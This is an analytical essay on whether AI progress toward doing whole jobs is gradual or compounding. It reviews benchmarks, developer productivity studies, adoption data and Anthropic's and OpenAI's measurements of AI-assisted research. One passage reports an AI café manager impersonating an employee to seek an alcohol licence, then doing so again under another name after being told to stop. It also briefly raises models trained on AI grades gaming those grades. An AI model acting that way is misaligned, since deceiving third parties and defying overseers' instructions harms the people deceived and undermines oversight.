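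Failures are also not entirely random. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that when a model has a 50% chance of success on a set of tasks, it completes about a third of them every time, another third some of the time and the rest never. If every attempt were a coin toss, the model would succeed in eight attempts out of eight on only one task in 256. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular things the model can't do, which more attempts won't fix. An employer can profitably give the model the tasks it always completes, but still needs a person to do the third that it never completes.

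In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue that an average success rate hides such differences. They measured separately whether agents produced consistent results, coped with small changes in their instructions and tools, accurately estimated their chance of success, and avoided severe errors. Newer models were much more capable but only a little more reliable by these measures. This slow improvement in reliability is better evidence for the gradual view than the 50% success rate, because a firm can plan around predictable failures but has to supervise an agent whose failures it can't foresee.

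### Tests on messy tasks

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers office work in 44 occupations, including real estate and financial advice. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which don't need a single correct answer because graders compare an AI system's answer with a human expert's. When OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, the best models beat the experts about 40% of the time. Wiblin reports that by July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time.

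The original scores came from human graders and the later ones from AI systems, which may favor AI writing. But less than a year earlier, AI graders still rated the human answers as better, so the improvement is probably real. The larger weakness is that someone has already defined each task and gathered the material for it. A financial adviser also has to notice that a client's circumstances have changed and decide which questions to ask.

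The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on complete projects that freelancers had done for paying clients, in fields such as design and architecture. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. At publication, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Much better agents came out the following winter, so this score is useful mainly as a baseline.

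AA-Briefcase is meant to simulate a full month of work in fields such as product management. The AI has to search thousands of disorganised files, balance the demands of several people and produce complex documents. According to Wiblin, Fable completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. Such all-or-nothing scores can change abruptly. If a project had 20 independent requirements and the AI met each of them 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 in 3% of projects. If it met each of them 97% of the time, it would meet all 20 in 54% of projects.

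In Vending-Bench 2, an AI system starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business. In mid-2025 the leading models finished with about $1,000, and a year later with about $10,000. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The models haggle and restock competently but seldom look for the most profitable overall strategy. The scores are hard to interpret because the best strategy is peculiar and relies on getting stock almost free and selling only high-margin items. Some newer models also earn less because their developers trained them not to use ruthless tactics.

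AI Village gives groups of AI agents practical goals in the real world rather than in a simulation. Over one to two years, its agents raised $2,000 for charity and organised a park event that 23 people attended. Earlier agents often lost track of what they were doing until a person intervened. Newer agents need less help but spend too much time planning.

The most realistic tests are two real businesses that Andon Labs has handed over to AI managers. Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and manages the staff through a messaging service. It also invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application. It tried to get an alcohol licence by impersonating an Andon Labs employee and, when told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. After two months of trading and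 $10,378 of sales, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

Luna, an AI manager based on Claude, runs a shop in San Francisco. Luna handles daily operations reasonably well but does hardly any long-term planning. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

These losses are weak evidence that AI manages worse than people do, because most new cafés fail under human managers too, and Andon Labs has no matching café run by a human. The AI's errors are stronger evidence. A human manager who ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove would usually notice the mistake and remember it, and one who impersonated a colleague twice would probably be fired.

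METR has also begun to test judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's results from November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tests include more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential gains on some capabilities but weaker performance on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

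That failure matters more for the compounding view than the eggs do. Automated AI research doesn't require skill at running a café, but it needs judgement about which experiments are worth doing, and designing a useful evaluation takes similar judgement.

### Whether skill carries over

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use in mathematics and programming, works best when a computer can check each attempt within seconds. A café manager may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, and even then the weather or a new competitor could have caused the result.

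If skill at checkable tasks carries over strongly to uncheckable ones, companies may be able to reach human-level management and research judgement by doing more of the same training. If it doesn't, they could produce AI systems that are superhuman at programming but still mediocre at running a research programme.

Earlier training gave good reason to expect that skills would carry over to new tasks. Models trained to follow instructions on a limited range of requests learned to do so for nearly everything users asked. But Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, argues that reasoning models broke this pattern, becoming far better at mathematics and programming while remaining unable to book a flight or organise an event. When agents did improve at longer practical tasks that winter, he attributed this to training specifically on such tasks.

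Training directly on each kind of messy work would take a lot of compute and time. Wiblin cites Ord's estimate that a model may learn only a millionth as much per unit of compute from this type of reinforcement learning as from the earlier method of predicting text. After hundreds of pages of reasoning, the model may learn only whether its final answer was right. The problem would be much worse for a job with one clear outcome a month, because a thousand attempts would take a thousand months of business. Simulations can speed up the attempts, but Vending-Bench shows how easily they can reward a strategy that few real businesses could use.

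AI graders could also score work that has no correct answer, as they now do for GDPval. That would make many more tasks checkable. How well it works depends on the graders' judgement, and METR's test with philosophical arguments suggests that models still judge less well than people. A model trained on poorly judged grades could become good mainly at getting high grades.

AI is clearly improving at messy tasks as well as clean ones. Nobody knows whether the gap between them is closing, and Wiblin thinks no existing test can show this. A tenfold rise in vending-machine profits can't be compared directly with a higher win rate on office tasks, because they are measured in different units.

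The gap between benchmark results and real work could be measured in time horizons. Naam finds that forecasts based on benchmark scores put the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, 33 times as high as his figure for real work at OpenAI, and that the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would do little to support the gradual view, because AI would close it in five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the gap keeps growing, it could add many years.

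However, part of Naam's gap comes from comparing real work with a projection. Claude Mythos Preview's measured horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes is only about 12 times his figure of 16 minutes. Most of that difference could be due to the testers' unfamiliarity with the software, which may have made them up to ten times slower. The gap for a single model is probably larger than twelvefold, because OpenAI's researchers had newer systems by October.

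OpenAI's figures don't settle how fast AI is improving at real work either. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both increases imply that the horizon doubled about every seven and a half months under Ord's model, but every two and a half to three months on the flatter curve that fits the October figures. Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark-based forecasts predicted. If that continues, AI will keep getting better at occasionally completing long tasks without becoming dependable enough to work alone.

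The kind of work also affects success rates, independently of its length. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. These results don't fit a simple division between clean coding, which is supposed to be AI's strength, and messier work.

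### Missing ingredients and saturated tests

Some gradualists think AI lacks an essential ability that more of the current kind of training won't provide. A common candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. A new employee becomes much more useful over the first few months, while an AI system soon stops improving. Others point to original insight or the human ability to learn a new skill from a few examples.

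The best reply is that such claims have often failed once companies improved their models further. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 many people in the industry thought agents would remain unreliable without continual learning or some other major advance. Two months later, programmers were giving Claude Opus 4.5 substantial projects to complete alone. As far as he could tell, developers had made no progress on these advances and had simply used more data and computing power. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, which weakens the claim that such models can't produce original results.

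The speed at which AI systems have saturated some tests, scoring so high that the tests can no longer measure progress, supports the same reply. On GDPval, the best models went in ten months from losing most comparisons with experts to winning nearly all of them. METR's original suite included tasks thousands of times longer than those GPT-3.5 could handle, and the leading models reached the upper end of that range within four years. Anyone who took an early score on either test as evidence of a fundamental limit would have been wrong.

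But a high test score can mislead. Second Thoughts notes that language models had surpassed people on a test of reading comprehension by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. Researchers choose test questions they can write down and mark, and companies then train on similar ones. The tests that AI masters are therefore a biased sample of human work.

Continual learning could still matter for longer jobs, even though agents finished a day's programming without it. In METR's tests, people have little chance to benefit from months of experience, which might be their advantage over AI. A good test would give an AI system and a person the same unfamiliar job for three months and compare how much each improved. If the AI stopped improving after the first week, and newer models did the same, the argument that AI is missing an essential ingredient would be much stronger.

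### From tests to whole jobs

A test can show that AI is capable of a task and roughly what the work costs. It shows much less about whether AI can do a job, which also includes deciding which tasks to do and recovering when one goes wrong. If a job involves ten tasks a day and AI completes each one correctly 95% of the time, it will finish only 60% of days and 8% of five-day weeks without an error. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the AI notices its mistakes and can correct them, which most tests don't measure. Even perfect scores on tests of realistic jobs wouldn't show how soon employers would replace workers with AI.

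A forecaster could learn more by following real work at a high success rate. If the 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks doubles every four months from 16 minutes, it will reach about 17 hours in October 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach nearly 3 hours. On the slow path that takes 20 years to reach a month's work at 99%, it will be about 50 minutes. A figure under an hour, while benchmark horizons continued to double every few months, would strongly favour the gradual view. A figure above ten hours would largely undermine the case that reliability alone takes decades, provided that OpenAI's researchers hadn't shifted the mix towards easier tasks.

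AA-Briefcase and the METR tests of judgement would help show whether AI skills carry over to new kinds of work or depend on training for each task. If a new model did far better on both without practice on similar work, that would strongly support the compounding view, because companies would have a plausible way to get from AI that does checkable tasks to AI that manages research. Scores that improved only after companies built special training for each test would favour slower progress, because somebody would have to repeat that effort for thousands of occupations unless AI could do it. Wiblin would treat a profit at Andon's shops as a major sign that AI was approaching the ability to do entire jobs. The result would be more convincing if the AI ran several businesses and was compared with human managers who had the same rent, stock and starting money.

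## Productivity experiments and adoption in firms

Testers usually measure AI by preparing a task and leaving the system to finish it. In a firm, people choose the work, hand some of it to AI, check the result and deliver it to a customer. Researchers can measure how much using AI raises people's output. Most of the detailed studies cover software work, where AI has advanced furthest, so their results probably overstate its effect on other office work.

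### From slower to probably faster

The best-known experiment, now mainly of historical interest, is reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real jobs of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

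The trial ran from February to June 2025. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used the main AI code editor before. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, which favours a person who already knows the code well. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% to 56%, but on artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server.

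The finding that programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed has held up better than the finding that AI slowed them down. It is a reason for caution about the enthusiasm that followed the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Wiblin recounts that Karpathy called AI agents "slop" that October and said two months later that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. But earlier reports of this kind were wrong about whether AI saved any time at all.

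METR (2026) tried to measure the change with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. With AI, their tasks took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so in both groups AI may have had no effect.

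METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 10%, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI saves about two-thirds of the total time, but if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

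Some developers in the trial also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Shorter experiments with higher pay might help. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop people from withholding tasks, but it would drive away even more of AI's keenest users.

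### A company that set out to double its output

Studies of company records avoid the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The officer chose to measure productivity by pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before merging them into the main version. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

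The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output, in the same months, of developers whose use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

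That estimate is uncertain, because enthusiastic developers may have adopted AI and changed how they worked at the same time. When He and colleagues averaged the gain over all the months after adoption, different statistical methods gave results from about 14% to 42%. But they found signs that the extra pull requests were real work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

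The company was also unusually well suited to benefit from AI. It put no limit on spending on AI tools, and much of its code was recent. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. The smaller gain in older projects fits the first METR trial, where the projects were old and large, and suggests that firms with decades of accumulated software may gain much less.

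The company had more trouble checking the extra code than writing it. It received 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers made up for the drop, reviewing 84% of pull requests, up from 19%.

### From lines of code to software that people use

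Even a merged pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which write code alongside a developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone.

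After adopting all three kinds of tool, developers made 180% more commits, or saved sets of changes, and worked on about 50% more projects. Demirer and colleagues did not estimate how autonomous agents affected releases, the finished versions that users can install. The fairer comparison is therefore between the 30% rise in releases and the 140% rise in commits from the other two kinds of tool.

Some of the increase in commits may reflect busy periods in which developers also try new tools. Developers who adopted Docker, a common tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run. Commits rose by 109% with interactive agents, so busy periods can explain only a small part of that increase.

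Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that people still have to carry out. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. If g is the factor by which output rose at one stage, the usual formula with their estimates makes the rise at the next stage

(0.75 × g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

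Even if g is infinite, this is only about 1.6. Applying it repeatedly gives the last column of the table, which shows what would happen if AI wrote unlimited code but did not help with later stages.

| Stage | Measured gain, all tools | Measured gain, autocomplete | Limit if AI only writes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 3.3 times | none |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
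| Commits | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Projects | 1.5 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

On this model, faster typing can add only a limited number of releases, and the autocomplete of 2022 had already added almost all of them. Interactive agents on their own raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit, so they must also have helped with later stages. Demirer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the gains in files, commits and pull requests, and expect the gap between code and products to narrow as AI takes over more of the work in between. The 20% gain counts against a gradualist who argues from the limit on faster typing that better coding models will add little.

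The elasticity of 0.25 is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy, and far below the value of 1 used in the simulations with the fastest growth. The estimate is rough because it comes from five data points on a single early tool. The gain in releases also varied widely by tool. Users of Claude Code published 29% more, while users of the interactive agents from GitHub and OpenAI published hardly any more, perhaps because different kinds of developers chose each tool.

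Customer demand is another limit. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before the spring of 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months, on Apple's store or on three others. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

They conclude that most of the extra apps are not reaching users. That may be too strong, since a smaller share of a larger total can still be more apps. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would reach ten ratings each month. Flat total use may also mean only that people have no more time to spend on their phones. App stores don't cover the software that firms write for themselves or sell to other firms, where much of the benefit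 might be.

### Whether review is a habit or a necessity

Review limits output in both studies, but what this implies about AI depends on why managers require it. If they insist on human review out of habit or because of liability, AI may already be able to do the job, and review only delays the point at which it replaces people. If they insist because AI's code is often unacceptable, the delay reflects a lack of capability.

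METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) supports the second explanation, at least for older models. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, AI agents try to fix real faults in open-source projects, and automated tests check their fixes. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, reviewed 296 AI contributions to three such projects and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Chan and colleagues, who argue for the compounding view, also accept that AI can do well on benchmarks without raising productivity.

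The agents in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work in response to a reviewer's comments. Revision can make a large difference. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects accepted most pull requests from Claude Code, but a person had to revise nearly half of the accepted ones first. The agent's work was useful but still took up human time.

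Some rejections have little to do with the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers dismissed some contributions as "slop" because the problem was already fixed, another contributor had submitted the same change, or the contribution broke the project's rules on AI. The duplicates count as a failure of capability, since an agent that checked the project's records properly would avoid them, but a better model would not help where a project restricts AI contributions.

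Rejection rates also partly reflect contributors' reputations. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2021 study, from before today's coding agents, in which projects merged 37% of pull requests from automated accounts and 73% of those from people. An older study of 659,501 pull requests found that a contributor's connections to the project improved the chances of acceptance more than including tests did.

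The company with the doubling target removed much of its human review, which came close to testing whether that review was necessary. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, so some of the old review may have been unnecessary. But He and colleagues could not observe outages, hidden defects or how hard the code will be to maintain, and such problems can take years to appear.

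### Reorganised firms and better models

Supporters of the compounding view can reply that firms have barely begun to reorganise, and that every study describes AI that its developers have since replaced. The evidence supports both points, but the two points imply different forecasts.

At the company with the target, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI. According to He and colleagues, the gain grew to about 50% after three months and almost 100% after nine, and was largest among heavy users. If most of that growth came from practice and new working methods, firms elsewhere would need months or years to catch up even if models stopped improving. Factories similarly needed time to adapt to the electric motor.

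Demirer and colleagues think better models mattered more. They looked separately at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, so everyone in the group had used it for about the same length of time. The group's gain fell and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the leading models. It rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. If they are right, productivity can jump within weeks of a new release, and a study of last year's tools is weak evidence about next year's.

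The two accounts are hard to separate because developers were using AI much more heavily in the same months that the models improved. He and colleagues found jumps after each major release, but they also found an equally large jump after an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model appeared. A firm could settle the question by giving some randomly chosen teams the new model and keeping the others on the old one for six months.

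The latest of these studies ends in the spring of 2026, so none covers the models released since. A small gain measured in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that the gain will be small in 2028. The finding that gains in code output shrink steeply before they reach released products deserves more weight, because it held for every kind of tool for which Demirer and colleagues could measure releases.

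### How widely firms use AI

Programmers have adopted AI quickly. More than 70% of developers used it daily in 2026, according to a survey cited by He and colleagues, who also mention that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who refused to use it. Demirer and colleagues report that the share of commits in public GitHub projects carrying Claude Code's signature passed 5% within about a year of the tool's release, and they consider this an undercount.

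The number of users is a poor measure of how much work AI does, and spending is a better one. A firm that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot and a firm that has AI write most of its software would both answer "yes" to a survey asking whether they use AI. At the company with the target, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer each month between July 2025 and April 2026. The number of pull requests rose only 1.7-fold, so the cost of AI per pull request grew more than tenfold, to about $19.

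The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide to how much a firm gains from it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised the quarterly number of code contributions by only 3.6%. Developers might have written much of that code almost as quickly without AI.

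Slow adoption outside software would delay the replacement date, but it would be weak evidence about the capability date, because a firm that hasn't tried the latest model reveals nothing about what the model can do.

### Signs of replacement in the labour market

Productivity gains don't imply that firms need fewer workers. At the company with the target, pull requests tripled while the number per active developer doubled, so about 50% more people were contributing code. Some of the additional contributors may have been managers rather than new hires, since adoption raised managers' output more than anyone else's.

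If AI begins to replace people, young workers may be affected first, because employers can stop recruiting more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff. A fall in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI, relative to other jobs, would therefore be an early sign of substitution. But remote work could also explain such a fall. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done on a computer, and many of them moved out of the office after 2020. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so employers may prefer people who already know the work.

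Researchers could separate the effects of remote work and AI by comparing jobs that are equally remote but differ in how much of the work AI can do. Timing would also help, because remote work spread two years before ChatGPT and about five years before capable coding agents. If young programmers' prospects worsened mainly after late 2025, even at firms whose staff had returned to the office, remote work would be an unlikely cause. He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers in how much AI raised their output, so these gains give firms no obvious reason to dispense with juniors in particular.

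Even clear evidence of this kind would concern only the date when AI replaces workers. Employers can also cut recruitment before AI can do the work, because they expect it to improve.

### How much finished output would have to rise

A 30% rise in releases per developer means each release takes 23% less of a developer's time. Cutting that time by 90% would require a tenfold rise in releases per developer, about three doublings beyond the level Demirer and colleagues measured. Developers would reach it around 2029 if each doubling took one year, and around 2041 if each took five.

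Progress may not be smooth. As long as a person has to approve every release, the speed of approval limits output, so studies will keep finding modest gains however good the AI becomes. Once firms can trust AI to approve releases too, the need for human time could drop suddenly. Modest gains for people who work with AI are therefore weak evidence about how soon AI could work without them.

The gradual view would be hard to defend if, by 2028, software firms were selling several times as much per hour of paid development work, on old code as well as new, while defects stayed level. The case against it would be stronger if growing firms also employed fewer programmers, because that would mean demand for software was not rising fast enough to keep them all in work. If new models instead doubled the amount of code again while releases stayed near 1.3 times their old level, gradualists would have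 good support for a late replacement date. To argue that AI also lags in capability, they would need evidence that experienced reviewers still rejected far more AI work than human work without knowing who or what had written it.

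## AI companies' measurements of their own research

AI companies should be the first to show whether AI can speed up its own development, because their staff can use a new model before customers do and better research tools directly improve what they sell. For most of 2026, the companies' figures showed AI doing more and more of the work, but there was no clear evidence that models were improving faster as a result. In November, however, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. It is still unclear whether the faster pace will last or increase.

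### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic has published the most figures. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share passed 90% in September, according to the company's stock market filing, which Rai cites in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Chan and colleagues quote vaguer statements from two rivals. Google says its staff use AI to some degree in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, and OpenAI says its staff use it in practically every part of the company.

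The amount of code has grown even faster than AI's share of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, but nobody claims that research is 45 times faster. Wiblin doubts that even instant, unlimited code would necessarily double the speed of research, because a laboratory needs only so much code and the rest of the work would then take up most of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

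Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement. Its staff chose cases in which a researcher had taken a wrong direction, and Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better one 64% of the time. Where the researcher seemed to have chosen well, the model improved on the choice only 20% of the time. AI systems judged which direction was better after seeing how the work had turned out. Improving one good decision in five would still be valuable, but only if researchers could tell which suggestions to follow.

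### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 Claude "leads", which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

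Anthropic's own Claude models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so Claude was grading work it had helped to do. Anthropic suggested that other laboratories could compute the same index and have outsiders check it, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

If the 26% of the work that AI leads took no human time and the other 74% went on as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, people would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. They may be doing so, since Claude helps with most of that work, but the index doesn't measure how fast they do it.

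According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, another Anthropic study, published in October, found that by August, agents directed by individual employees were working six times as many hours as those employees. Those hours count computation and tool use, whether or not the result was useful. Yet the agents spent about 80% of each session waiting for human input. The share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. According to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%*, reading everything the agents produced could take some teams more than half of the working week.

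Gradualists and their opponents can both cite the time agents spend waiting as evidence. If agents mostly wait for routine approvals, a company that trusted them more could get up to five times as much work from the same sessions. But if they wait because they can't decide what to do next, adding more agents will help little until their judgement improves.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a judgement it based on its own measurements. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still involved human help. If that was also true in October, when agents succeeded at 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% of the tasks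 without help.

Naam reads OpenAI's chart of these results as nearly flat at high reliability, though success rates on the longer tasks have at least doubled since March. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

AI does much better when a problem has a clear score. Using the companies' system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), Cunningham and colleagues find that AI generally beats people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. The same system cards report low success rates for complex debugging. The Next Web describes an AI safety problem on which Anthropic's agents scored 97% and two human researchers scored 23%.

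AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and people may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But the result fits OpenAI's figures and METR's tests of judgement. AI can do nearly all the programming in a project without producing research that experts accept.

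### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These measures describe the work that goes into research, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how fast the models themselves improved. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including results for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

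METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. METR's central figures are compatible with that finding, because if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it only about 1.8-fold.

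Estimates have risen as newer models have entered the data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's higher figure also includes unreleased models. From public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace.

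Wiblin made roughly that argument in July. Mythos brought six months of progress in three months. Over the next two months, its successor improved at the old rate, even though staff were already using Mythos in their research. He suspected that Anthropic had simply trained a much larger model earlier than expected, but added that renewed acceleration would be a big deal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three more unreleased models finished training between July and October, and that a single jump no longer fits the data once their scores are included.

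METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The benchmarks also cover tasks that are easy to check, where AI would be expected to improve fastest. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster by comparison.

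Anthropic also has a financial interest in the answer, because it is preparing to sell shares and tells investors in its filing that using Claude internally is continuously accelerating its development. METR's independence therefore matters, even though Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

Staff impressions are much less reliable. In informal polls in October, employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

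### Progress across the industry

The acceleration is less visible elsewhere. According to Wiblin, the ECI began to rise two to three times as fast in September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The best score has since risen at a roughly constant 14 points a year. If AI had doubled the pace of the whole industry during 2026, the rate should have approached 28 points a year. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times.

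METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The difference could also arise because a company that starts behind can improve quickly without raising the industry's best score. Public indices also leave out unreleased models, so they will show an acceleration late if companies keep their best systems for internal use.

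A few months of data can't show whether progress has sped up, either. If the rate doubled from 14 points a year, the gain over a quarter would be only 3.5 points larger, and one unusually large model can produce a difference of that size. Over two years the gain would be 28 points larger, which would be hard to miss.

### A faster pace and a compounding one

A one-off doubling of speed would cut the time needed for the remaining advances from, say, 20 years to ten, but the compounding view predicts that the pace will keep rising.

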